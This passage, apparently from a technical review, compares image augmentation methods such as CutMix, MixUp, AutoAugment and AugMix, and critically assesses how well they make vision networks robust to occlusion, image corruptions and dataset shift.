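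All three networks, including the "ordinary" one, apparently trained with RandAugment. The table therefore measures what MixUp and CutMix add to RandAugment, and they might add more to a simpler training recipe.

On CIFAR-100 the results were different. These are the accuracies of DeiT-Tiny, a smaller transformer:

| Training | Intact | 50% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.68% | 51.41% | 13.25% |
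| MixUp | 73.06% | 53.55% | 16.01% |
| CutMix | 79.58% | 70.25% | 35.82% |
| Attentive-CutMix | 80.27% | 71.01% | 12.03% |
| AutoMix | 81.12% | 77.09% | 67.52% |

With half of the image hidden, the CutMix network kept 88% of its clean accuracy, compared with 77% for the ordinary network and 73% for MixUp. CutMix did improve relative robustness here. Perhaps networks trained on ImageNet already learn to cope with fragments because its training set is much larger, which would leave CutMix less to add.

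The last two rows show later variants of CutMix. Attentive-CutMix uses a second network to choose which parts of the partner image to paste, and AutoMix learns how to mix while the classifier trains. Their accuracies differ by less than a point on intact images but by 55 points when 80% of the image is hidden, where Attentive-CutMix does slightly worse than ordinary training. Clean accuracy is therefore almost useless for choosing an augmentation to handle heavy occlusion.

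Some of the scores are odd. Jin and colleagues' MergeMix pastes the regions that get the most attention in a transformer from one image into another. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-Small network trained with it classified 51.7% of the test images correctly when half of each image was hidden, and 64.8% when 80% was hidden. Hiding more of an image can't add information about the object, and a 13-point rise on 10,000 images is too large to be chance, so the score must partly depend on how the covering itself affects the network.

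### What a patch adds to the image

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, turned this point into a general objection. A patch removes information but also adds some, such as straight edges and corners. In their example, two networks distinguish cats from trucks. The first recognizes cats only by their pointed ears, and the second uses the whole animal. If a large rectangle covers the ears, the first network fails because its only clue is gone. The second may also fail if the rectangle's edges look like the side of a truck. The usual test counts both as failures to cope with occlusion, although the second network could have recognized the cat behind a different covering.

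They tested for this by looking at which wrong answers the networks gave. If a patch only removed information, one would expect the extra errors to spread over many classes. If it adds something that looks like a truck, the extra errors should pile up on "truck". Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained each network five times. For run $r$ and class $k$, let $u_{r,k}$ be the increase in wrong predictions of class $k$ when patches cover the images, scaled by the number of classes, with decreases left out. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest average increase. Their data interference index is

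$$\mathrm{DI} = \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\frac{u_{r,k^*}}{\sum_k u_{r,k}}\right] \times \mathbb{E}_r\big[u_{r,k^*}\big].$$

The first factor is the share of the extra errors that go to the most common wrong class, and the second is the average size of that increase. The index is high only if many extra errors go to the same class across runs. For scale, mild Gaussian noise gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network an index of 0.09.

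With large black patches, the same network had an index of 1.25. Networks trained without patches tended to misclassify covered CIFAR-10 images as trucks. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed the truck class and retrained, the most common wrong prediction became "ship", so the problem isn't limited to one class.

The objection is often put more strongly, as a claim that patch tests favour networks trained on patches. The evidence for that is mixed:

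| Training | CIFAR-10, black patches | CIFAR-10, pieces of other photographs | CIFAR-100, black patches | CIFAR-100, pieces of other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.25 | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| MixUp | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| CutMix | 2.20 | 0.08 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

On CIFAR-10, CutMix had the highest interference from black patches and the lowest from pieces of other photographs, which are what it trains on. That fits the claim if "patches" means patches of the same kind. But on CIFAR-100, CutMix had the highest interference from pieces of other photographs. Patch tests are therefore biased, but the direction of the bias depends on the patch and the dataset, so simply lowering the scores of networks trained on patches can't correct for it.

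Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also objected that the test doesn't distinguish networks that are less accurate overall from networks that are more sensitive to occlusion. They split CIFAR-100 into typical images and unusual ones, which a network gets right only if it has trained on a similar unusual image. With parts of the images covered, accuracy was much lower for the unusual group. But that group's accuracy was already lower on uncovered images, and accuracy fell at the same rate in both groups, so they differed in absolute robustness but not in relative robustness.

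### iOcclusion

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett proposed a measure called iOcclusion, short for interplay occlusion, which compares a network's accuracy on training images and test images:

$$\mathrm{iOcclusion}_p = \left|\frac{A(D^p_{\mathrm{train}}) - A(D^p_{\mathrm{test}})}{A(D_{\mathrm{train}}) - A(D_{\mathrm{test}})}\right|.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and $D^p$ is a dataset with $p$ percent of each image covered. The denominator is the gap between training and test accuracy on the original images, and the numerator is the same gap on the covered images.

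A network is more accurate on the images it trained on than on test images. If it is robust, it should still recognize many of its training images when they are lightly occluded, so the gap between the two accuracies should stay wide. If it is fragile, occlusion lowers both accuracies toward chance and the gap closes. An artefact such as a truck-like edge affects training and test images alike, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel much of its effect.

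The standard version covers either the most important or the least important pixels, with equal probability, rather than rectangles. It finds these pixels with Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction.

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's gap was 5.47 points on intact images and 1.06 points with 30% covered, so its iOcclusion is about 0.19. For CutMix, the gap grew from 4.60 to 5.49 points, giving an iOcclusion of 1.19.

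The next table compares this measure with plain accuracy when 30% of each image is covered. The figures for uniform patches come from a shorter companion paper, *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion* (Marcu, 2022). The other two columns come from Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, who cut their patches from other photographs. FMix, a relative of CutMix, pastes irregular shapes. The last row shows a version of FMix that uses only three fixed shapes throughout training.

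| Training | Accuracy, uniform patch | Accuracy, photographic patch | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.6% | 48.0% | 0.21 |
| MixUp | 52.6% | 58.7% | 0.57 |
| CutMix | 82.4% | 76.6% | 1.09 |
| FMix | 82.7% | 78.0% | 1.46 |
| Three fixed shapes | 66.4% | 60.8% | 1.20 |

iOcclusion does not change the order of MixUp and CutMix. CutMix is well ahead on every measure, and MixUp is ahead of ordinary training. Only the network with three fixed shapes changes position. It is close to MixUp on accuracy with photographic patches, but iOcclusion puts it level with CutMix, given an uncertainty of about 0.2 in each score. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's explanation is that this network is robust to missing information but easily confused by rectangular edges, so the usual test underrates it.

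That may well be right, but iOcclusion also has problems. A network that lost no accuracy when images were covered would keep the same gap between training and test accuracy, and so score 1. CutMix and FMix score more than 1, which can only happen if covering lowers their accuracy more on test images than on training images. That hardly suggests greater robustness on new images, which are the ones that matter in use.

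Marcu trained networks on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced at random, so that they could only memorize. On test images they did no better than guessing, whether or not the images were covered. With half of each image covered, iOcclusion was about 15% for ordinary training and 48% for FMix, because the FMix network still gave the memorized labels for many of its half-covered training images. Marcu counts this as a success for iOcclusion, since plain accuracy doesn't distinguish the two networks. But one could equally argue that users wouldn't consider either network robust, since neither can classify new images.

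The measure also stops working under heavy occlusion. With 70% of the image covered, the gaps were 0.35 points for ordinary training, 0.13 for MixUp and 0.86 for CutMix, with uncertainties of about the same size. At 90%, the gaps were all below 0.3 points.

The most useful result here is probably that CutMix beats MixUp whether the occlusion is a plain rectangle, a piece of another photograph or a set of pixels chosen by Grad-CAM. Because the advantage holds for three such different types of occlusion, it is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them, at least on CIFAR-10.

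### Practice with hidden regions and clean accuracy

Occlusion training that makes a network robust might also lower its accuracy on intact images, because part of the training is spent on fragments that rarely appear in the test set. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on ImageNet, where earlier attempts to use erasing had often brought little or no benefit.

They put two copies of every image into each minibatch, one intact and one with regions hidden, and called this joint training. In one version, they divided the image into a four-by-four grid and hid each cell with a fixed probability. In another, they placed several Cutout squares at random. They also tried placing a square over the region that most influenced a network's prediction. As a control, they trained networks on two intact copies of each image, to rule out extra exposure to the data as the cause of any gain.

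| Network | Two intact copies | One copy with hidden cells, best setting | Share hidden at best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.40% | 77.02% | 50% |
| VGG16 with batch normalization | 74.95% | 75.02% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 72.37% | 72.41% | 40% |
| AlexNet | 57.34% | 57.36% | 10% |

Only ResNet-50 improved noticeably. The other differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which averaged 0.14 points, and they come from the best of five settings. ResNet-50 reached 77.25% with six 84-pixel squares, which together hide about half of a 224-pixel image, but this was a single run.

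Joint training seemed to be necessary. When each image appeared only once, sometimes intact and sometimes with hidden cells, ResNet-50 mostly did worse than with no hiding. This seems to conflict with the gain that Yun and colleagues got from ordinary Cutout on the same network without duplicate copies. One possible reason for the difference is the amount hidden, since a single Cutout square covers much less than half of the image.

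The last column of the table shows how much of the image to hide in training for the best clean accuracy. Fong and Vedaldi read it as a measure of how much occlusion each network can handle, about 10% for AlexNet and at least 50% for ResNet-50. But all of their test images were intact, so a network might handle more or less occlusion than that in use. The experiment does show that a strong network can train on half-hidden images without losing clean accuracy, so a user can prepare for occlusion without giving up that accuracy.

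MergeMix's loss similarly adds the error on each intact image to the error on the mixed one. With half of the image hidden, the MergeMix network kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy. With 80% hidden, it kept 81%, compared with 70% for CutMix. Jin and colleagues attribute this to how MergeMix selects image regions, but the intact copies may also contribute. A fair comparison would give CutMix the same extra copies.

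### Network or augmentation?

DeiT-Small trained without MixUp or CutMix kept 90% of its accuracy with half of the image hidden, whereas Zhong and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained without erasing kept 26%. The network may matter far more than the augmentation, though this comparison alone doesn't establish that. A vision transformer divides an image into small tiles and lets every tile draw on information from every other, so in principle it can ignore the hidden ones. A convolutional network such as ResNet combines neighbouring pixels first, which mixes the covering into its description of the areas beside it.

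But the two tests differ in nearly everything else. One used large photographs and the other 32-pixel images. Zhong and colleagues covered a single rectangle, while Jin and colleagues presumably hid many scattered pieces, which leaves parts visible all over the object. A single block hiding 90% of an ImageNet image would have left only a frame about 6 pixels wide, and DeiT-Small could hardly have classified 34% of the images correctly from that.

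Their CIFAR-100 results allow a fairer, though narrow, comparison between two transformers. With half of the image hidden, switching from DeiT-Tiny to ViT-Small raised accuracy by 2 points under ordinary training, while switching from ordinary training to CutMix raised it by 19 points for DeiT-Tiny and 15 for ViT-Small. With 80% hidden, changing the network added 9 points and CutMix added more than 20. So augmentation mattered more than the choice between these two closely related networks.

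A comparison between a transformer and a convolutional network would need the same images, augmentations and occlusion for both. Even then, the occlusion could favour one of them. On Marcu and Prügel-Bennett's interference index, networks with the same ordinary training ranged from about 0.3 for PyramidNet to 1.3 for a ResNet, and they concluded that patch tests would give biased comparisons between architectures.

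It is therefore unclear whether architecture or augmentation matters more. But a developer can choose both, and CutMix made all three transformers that Jin and colleagues tested more accurate on hidden objects.

### AutoAugment

There appears to be no good occlusion test of AutoAugment alone on ordinary photographs. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested AutoAugment. Jin and colleagues apparently used RandAugment for every network, so their results can't show what RandAugment or a similar policy contributes. *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes AutoAugment in a benchmark that also tests occlusion, but it uses near-infrared images of veins, which are a poor guide to results on ordinary photographs.

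Any claim that AutoAugment makes a network robust to occlusion is for now a guess. The shifts and shears in its policies push part of an object out of the frame, which is a mild form of occlusion, but the published policies leave out Cutout, and nothing in them hides the middle of an object. Where a published recipe combines AutoAugment with Cutout, Cutout is the more likely source of a gain.

### From patches to real objects

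All of these experiments used occlusion added by software, which differs from real occlusion in several ways. A real object in front has its own class, and a network may reasonably predict that class instead of the class of the object behind it. Real occlusion also hides some parts more often than others. A parked car hides a pedestrian's legs far more often than the head, whereas Cutout can place its squares anywhere.

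The closest evidence comes from tests with patches that Marcu and Prügel-Bennett cut from other photographs. These patches have colours and textures, and some contain a recognizable piece of another object. CutMix's lead over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 was 42 points with uniform patches and 29 points with photographic ones, as the ordinary network did better and the CutMix network did worse. The two figures come from separate papers, so the change is approximate, but it suggests that a test with blank patches exaggerates the benefit, though it correctly shows that there is one.

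An occluder cut from a photograph is still a randomly placed rectangle, like the ones CutMix trains on. CutMix's remaining lead of 29 points could shrink again if a fence or a branch hid the object instead.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett also tried a more practical task, detecting whether a photograph contains a hard hat. The hats vary in size and position, unlike the large, centred objects in CIFAR-10. With 30% of each image covered, accuracy was 68.0% with ordinary training and 69.6% with CutMix, and both figures varied by 10 points or more between runs. The same networks scored 0.39 and 1.42 on iOcclusion. Despite the gap in iOcclusion scores, the difference in average accuracy is too small to notice in use, but the results vary too much between runs to rule out a useful gain from CutMix.

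Training with blank squares probably teaches a network something that carries over to real occlusion, because one that has learned to recognize a frog from its legs can use the legs whatever is covering the head. Measuring how much carries over requires photographs in which one object really stands in front of another, and a comparison set showing the same objects in full view. When the likely occluders are known in advance, as in a factory or an operating theatre, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett recommend testing with those objects rather than using their own general measure.

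## Robustness to noise, blur, weather and other image corruptions

When a car hides half of a pedestrian, the other half stays sharp, whereas noise, blur and fog change almost every pixel but leave the whole person in view. Training a model to handle one problem may not help with the other. CutMix did very well on hidden objects but gives no protection against corruption in the tests below.

### The methods compared

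Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods directly in their AugMix paper. They trained four convolutional networks with each method and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, whose 15 corruptions did not appear in training. The table gives error rates averaged over the four networks. Its last two rows show adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and AugMix, the method the paper proposes.

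| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | Increase | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% | 23.6 points | 55.6% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 25.3 | 56.1% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 25.3 | 55.5% |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 5.0% | 26.0% | 21.0 | 52.5% |
| MixUp | 5.2% | 23.5% | 18.3 | 52.6% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 9.9 | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 7.4 | 38.3% |

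Every method except adversarial training has a clean error between 4.9% and 5.4%, so higher overall accuracy can't explain the differences on corrupted images. MixUp and AutoAugment improved relative robustness on this test. Both beat ordinary training on all four networks and both datasets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the MixUp networks used a lower weight decay than the others, as Zhang and colleagues recommended, so part of their gain could come from that setting.

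The gains were smaller with more classes. MixUp removed 19% of the ordinary networks' errors on CIFAR-10-C but only about 5% on CIFAR-100-C.

Cutout had the lowest clean error but one of the highest corruption errors. Its corruption error was higher than that of ordinary training in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, though usually by about a point or less. A developer who chose between Cutout and MixUp by clean accuracy would pick Cutout, although MixUp is the better choice for noisy or blurred images.

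The adversarially trained networks' accuracy fell by only 9.9 percentage points when images were corrupted, but they misclassified 17% of clean images, and on corrupted images they were barely more accurate than ordinary networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested how stable predictions are over sequences in which an image gradually changes, for instance by getting brighter. Ordinary networks changed their prediction between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% for MixUp, 4.3% for AutoAugment, 4.9% for Cutout, 5.2% for CutMix and 1.6% for AugMix.

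### How AugMix works

AugMix makes several altered versions of one image, using operations from AutoAugment's list, and averages them much as MixUp averages two images. All the versions show the same object, so the label stays as it was. For each training image, the software does the following:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths. One chain might rotate the image, while another shifts it and then posterizes it.
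2. Apply each chain to a separate copy of the original image.
3. Average the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blend this average with the original, giving the original a weight of $m$.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second augmented version.
6. Compute a loss that penalizes both a wrong prediction on the original and disagreement among the predictions for the three versions.

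With the default settings, the original image has an average weight of one half and each of the three chains one sixth, which keeps the object recognizable. Three short chains give similar variety to one long series of operations but damage the image less. A long series can degrade an image until its label no longer fits.

The penalty in step 6 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $p_0$ is the network's prediction for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its predictions for the two augmented versions, and $\bar p$ is the average of all three, the loss is

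$$\ell(p_0, y) + \frac{\gamma}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network chooses between dog and cat and gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 and 0.3 on the two altered versions. The average is 0.6 and the divergence is about 0.14. If all three predictions agreed, it would be zero, even if they were all wrong. The label enters only through the first term.

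Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on a WideResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 23.9% | 49.6% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with the consistency penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains, without the penalty | 13.1% | 39.8% |
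| AugMix (mixed chains and the penalty) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the gain comes from the random operations. On CIFAR-10-C they account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points, mixing the chains adds 3.9, and the penalty adds 1.9. The penalty adds more on CIFAR-100-C, where it contributes 3.9 points.

Random chains also did much better than AutoAugment's learned policy, perhaps because its 25 fixed sub-policies give a network less variety.

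Adding MixUp to AugMix raised the error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect manifold intrusion, in which a blended image matches an image of another class.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail, such as fur. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) used this to explain why an augmentation can help with one corruption and hurt with another.

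For a corruption $C$ and an image $X$, they measured how much of the change lies in the high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X) - X)\|^2}{\|C(X) - X\|^2},$$

where $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Most of the content of natural photographs is at low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies equally, so it changes fine detail far more, relative to what was there. Blur also acts mainly on fine detail, because it removes it. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

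Networks can classify images from fine detail that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues filtered out the low frequencies from ImageNet images, which left images in which people could barely see anything. Networks trained and tested on these images were still more than 50% accurate. A network that relies on such detail will do badly when noise obscures that detail.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images discourages this reliance, but at a price. These are error rates for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, with AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations removed:

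| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise in training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Shot noise | 32.3% | 7.7% | 21.7% |
| Glass blur | 43.2% | 19.5% | 23.8% |
| Pixelation | 26.8% | 10.2% | 29.3% |
| Fog | 10.0% | 28.1% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 17.8% | 43.0% | 4.7% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 22.7% | 17.1% | 13.9% |

Training with noise cut errors on shot noise by three-quarters but nearly tripled errors on fog. Adversarial training had a similar effect, with a 27.4% error rate on fog. Both methods made the network rely more on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

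Whether noise training helps overall depends on how one averages the errors. It reduced the average error from 22.7% to 17.1%. But on a version of mCE that divides each error by the ordinary network's, it scored 98, barely better than the ordinary network's 100, because large relative increases in error on fog and contrast nearly cancelled the gains on noise. AutoAugment scored 64 on the same measure.

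AutoAugment did better than ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the variety of its augmentations. But they apparently kept Equalize and AutoContrast in the policy. Both change contrast, so the very low error on contrast changes may come partly from training on similar changes. They also found that the AutoAugment network was less robust than the ordinary one to perturbations at some frequencies.

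The frequency account also helps explain Cutout's results. Cutout removes a region but leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. An animal's fur around the blank square, for example, is as sharp and noise-free as before, so nothing in training discourages the network from relying on fine texture. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this by adding one wave pattern at a time to the CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network and the Cutout network both handled low-frequency patterns but did very badly on high-frequency ones, where the ordinary network's error exceeded 80%.

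Patch Gaussian, a method that Lewy and Mańdziuk describe, adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image instead of blanking it, so the network has to recognize part of the object through noise while the rest stays clear. Networks trained with it had lower error on corrupted images than those trained with Cutout alone, noise alone or Cutout followed by noise, and they kept high accuracy on clean images. Random Erasing also uses noise, but the noise completely replaces the pixels, so the network can't learn to recognize objects through it. Random Erasing might therefore help less, though none of these comparisons includes it.

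MixUp's advantage is harder to explain, and Yin and colleagues did not test MixUp. A blend has lower contrast than either photograph and contains a faint second image, so it looks slightly like a scene in fog, and training on blends might help with similar corruptions. MixUp also makes a network's output less sensitive to small input changes, which might help with noise. Averages over 15 corruptions can't distinguish between these explanations.

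Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not guarantee robustness to that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns but worse on fog, and its error on the densest fog rose from 25.7% to 53.7%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because low frequencies make up most of the image. Random noise also does not look much like fog even when their frequencies match, because the waves line up differently.

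The results also vary with the data. AutoAugment slightly increased errors on pixelated CIFAR-10 images, but in the same paper it reduced the error rate on pixelated ImageNet images from 41.7% to 31.9%. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A sensitivity measured on small CIFAR images may therefore not hold for large photographs.

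### Results on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last four columns below are corruption errors relative to AlexNet's 100.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 80.6 | 79 | 84 | 75 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 | 67 | 81 | 75 |
| Random policies | 23.6% | 76.1 | 70 | 82 | 72 |
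| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 22.8% | 72.7 | 69 | 80 | 64 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 73.4 | 73 | 78 | 63 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3 | 69 | 76 | 69 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 | 61 | 63 | 63 |

Patch Uniform works like Patch Gaussian but uses uniform noise, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. MaxBlur pooling changes the network rather than the data. Stylized ImageNet adds copies of the training photographs repainted in other styles, which changes their texture.

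The results for Patch Uniform fit the frequency explanation well because it reduced the noise score by 12 points but did not change the fog score. AutoAugment improved both scores.

On ImageNet, AugMix had the best score of any single method, but its lead was smaller than on CIFAR. The learned AutoAugment policy beat random policies, the reverse of the CIFAR result, so searching for a policy may help more on ImageNet. However, the AutoAugment and AugMix networks trained for 180 epochs, apparently longer than the others, which could explain some of their advantage.

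The size of these gains also depends on the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, about four points better than the 80.6 in this table. Measured against 76.7, AutoAugment's gain would be 4.0 points instead of 7.9, and AugMix's would be 8.3 instead of 12.2.

The ImageNet comparison leaves out MixUp, Cutout and CutMix, so it doesn't test whether MixUp's good result on small images carries over to large ones.

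### When the training resembles the test

Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that also appear in the test, but an operation with a different name can have much the same effect as a test corruption. For example, a photograph averaged with a copy of itself shifted sideways looks much like one with motion blur. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained CIFAR-10 networks on overlaid copies of images altered with a single type of operation. Geometric operations such as shifts greatly reduced errors on motion blur even though no training image had been blurred, while colour operations did not help.

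To measure such resemblance, they recorded how a transformation $t$ changes the output $\hat f$ of a trained network's last hidden layer, averaged over 100 images:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations with similar values of $f$ affect the network in similar ways, even if their code has nothing in common. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

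$$d = \min_{a} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|,$$

where $a$ ranges over 100,000 random draws from the augmentation method and $c$ over 100 random versions of the corruption. They called it the minimal sample distance.

The formula uses the distance to the nearest draw rather than the average distance because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The minimal distance also stayed small, but the average distance grew steadily as impulse noise became rarer, so it predicted the errors badly.

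They then trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Larger subsets have more chances of a close match, so variety in general could explain some of this correlation. But individual operations also affected specific corruptions. Adding Solarize, which creates bright spots, reduced the distance to impulse noise and had little effect on the distance to motion blur, while horizontal shifts did the reverse. The measure worked poorly for brightness changes and did not predict AutoAugment's results on fog.

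If the gains come from augmentations resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like the usual set, adjusting their strength so that ordinary networks had about the same error rate on both sets. All figures below, including those for ImageNet-C, are plain error rates.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10, new corruptions | ImageNet-C | ImageNet, new corruptions |
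|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.3% | 56.6% |

On CIFAR-10, AugMix's advantage over ordinary training fell from 15.9 points on the original corruptions to 11.1 on the new ones. AutoAugment's fell from 7.6 to 6.1, and Patch Gaussian's from 10.0 to 3.3. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian's advantage almost disappeared. A method built around one type of noise apparently transfers less well than a varied one. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

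AutoAugment's two-point advantage on the ten new ImageNet corruptions comes almost entirely from two of them, a noise pattern called blue sample noise and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. On the other eight, its error was 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training and 54.3% for AugMix. The checkerboard result is interesting because occlusion tests of AutoAugment are lacking. Its error there was 43.8%, against 49.4% for ordinary training, perhaps because AutoAugment's shifts and rotations leave blank areas in the training images. But a regular grid is an unusual form of occlusion, so the result may not apply to other forms.

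Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of how much direct overlap reduces error. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment and measured an error of 23.9% for a WideResNet trained with it. Mintun and colleagues, who apparently left them in, measured 19.4% on the same type of network. The two groups' results for ordinary training and for AugMix agree to within 0.1 points, so the overlapping operations probably account for most of the difference.

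Training directly on corruptions also seems to help most with similar corruptions. For each of 13 corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained a network on the other corruptions and tested it on the one left out. The error on Gaussian blur fell from 27.3% to 5.5%, probably because the training images included other types of blur. The error on fog, which none of the other corruptions closely resembles, only fell from 10.0% to 9.4%.

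The same caution applies to newer methods. In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) cut out visually prominent patches, blend in fractal patterns, rotate the most prominent parts and apply Gaussian blur to the rest. They then enlarge the patches and blend them into the same image, keeping its label. In training, they alternate at random between this, MixUp, CutMix and a related method. They report better robustness than earlier methods, but any gain on blurred test images would partly come from the blur used in training.

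### The flat-minima explanation

In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) look for a more general explanation in the network's weights. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, which is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss and sharp if they raise it quickly. A small change to an input can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. They argue that if a network has a low loss on every image close to a training image, it must also have a low loss for every set of weights close to its own.

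The argument assumes that an augmentation can produce every image within some small distance of the original. Yoo and Yoon then bound the error on a shifted distribution $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\text{error on } \mathcal{T} < \text{error on augmented data} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{T}) + \text{complexity term}.$$

A flatter minimum reduces the complexity term. The middle term measures the difference between the original distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the shifted one, which augmentation does not change. Foggy and clear images are easy to tell apart, so for thick fog this term is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. The theory may therefore describe a real tendency, but it does not guarantee robustness to severe corruption.

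It also excludes MixUp, because MixUp changes labels. Yoo and Yoon did not test Cutout or AutoAugment either. They compared AugMix and RandAugment with PixMix, a relative of AugMix that blends other pictures into the image, and with DeepAugment and StyleAug, which alter images with a neural network. The second column shows how many augmented images fell within a distance of 0.5 from the original.

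| Training | Close to the original | CIFAR-100, clean error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 35.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 25.8% | 46.6% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 25.3% | 35.1% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 50.8% | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | 0% | 61.2% | 70.9% |

Yoo and Yoon conclude that augmentations make networks more robust when they produce more images close to the original. The methods that produce almost no such images had the highest corruption errors, but PixMix produces far fewer of them than AugMix and still did much better on corrupted images. DeepAugment and StyleAug also did badly on clean images, and corruption added only 11.6 and 9.7 points to their errors, compared with 13.0 for AugMix. Their high corruption errors on CIFAR-100 therefore reflect low accuracy in general rather than unusual sensitivity to corruption.

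The assumption is also doubtful for AugMix. Each augmented image depends on about a dozen random strengths and weights, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers. AugMix can therefore move an image in only a few of the possible directions and cannot produce most of the images near the original. Counting the augmented images that are close to the original does not reveal this.

The ImageNet results are the hardest to explain. AugMix and DeepAugment placed almost the same share of images within a distance of 40 from the original (1.13% and 1.10%). But with a ResNet-18, DeepAugment reduced the corruption error from 69.4% to 56.7%, while AugMix reduced it only to 69.3%.

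## New test sets, new domains and under-represented groups

Researchers add noise and simulated fog with software, so they know exactly how the test images differ from the training images. When test images come from a new source, the differences are harder to identify and even harder to imitate in training. Augmentation can help a lot with these shifts when objects appear in unfamiliar styles, but it does little when the scenes change.

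### A second test set for the same task

The mildest natural shift is a re-collected test set, such as ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1, which researchers made for CIFAR-10 in 2018. Cubuk and colleagues tested their best network on CIFAR-10.1. It was a PyramidNet trained with AutoAugment, Cutout and ShakeDrop, a regularizer that randomly disturbs the network's layers. Its error was 4.4%, 2.9 points higher than on the original test set. CIFAR-10.1's creators had reported an error of 7.7% for a PyramidNet with ShakeDrop but no AutoAugment, 4.6 points higher than on the original.

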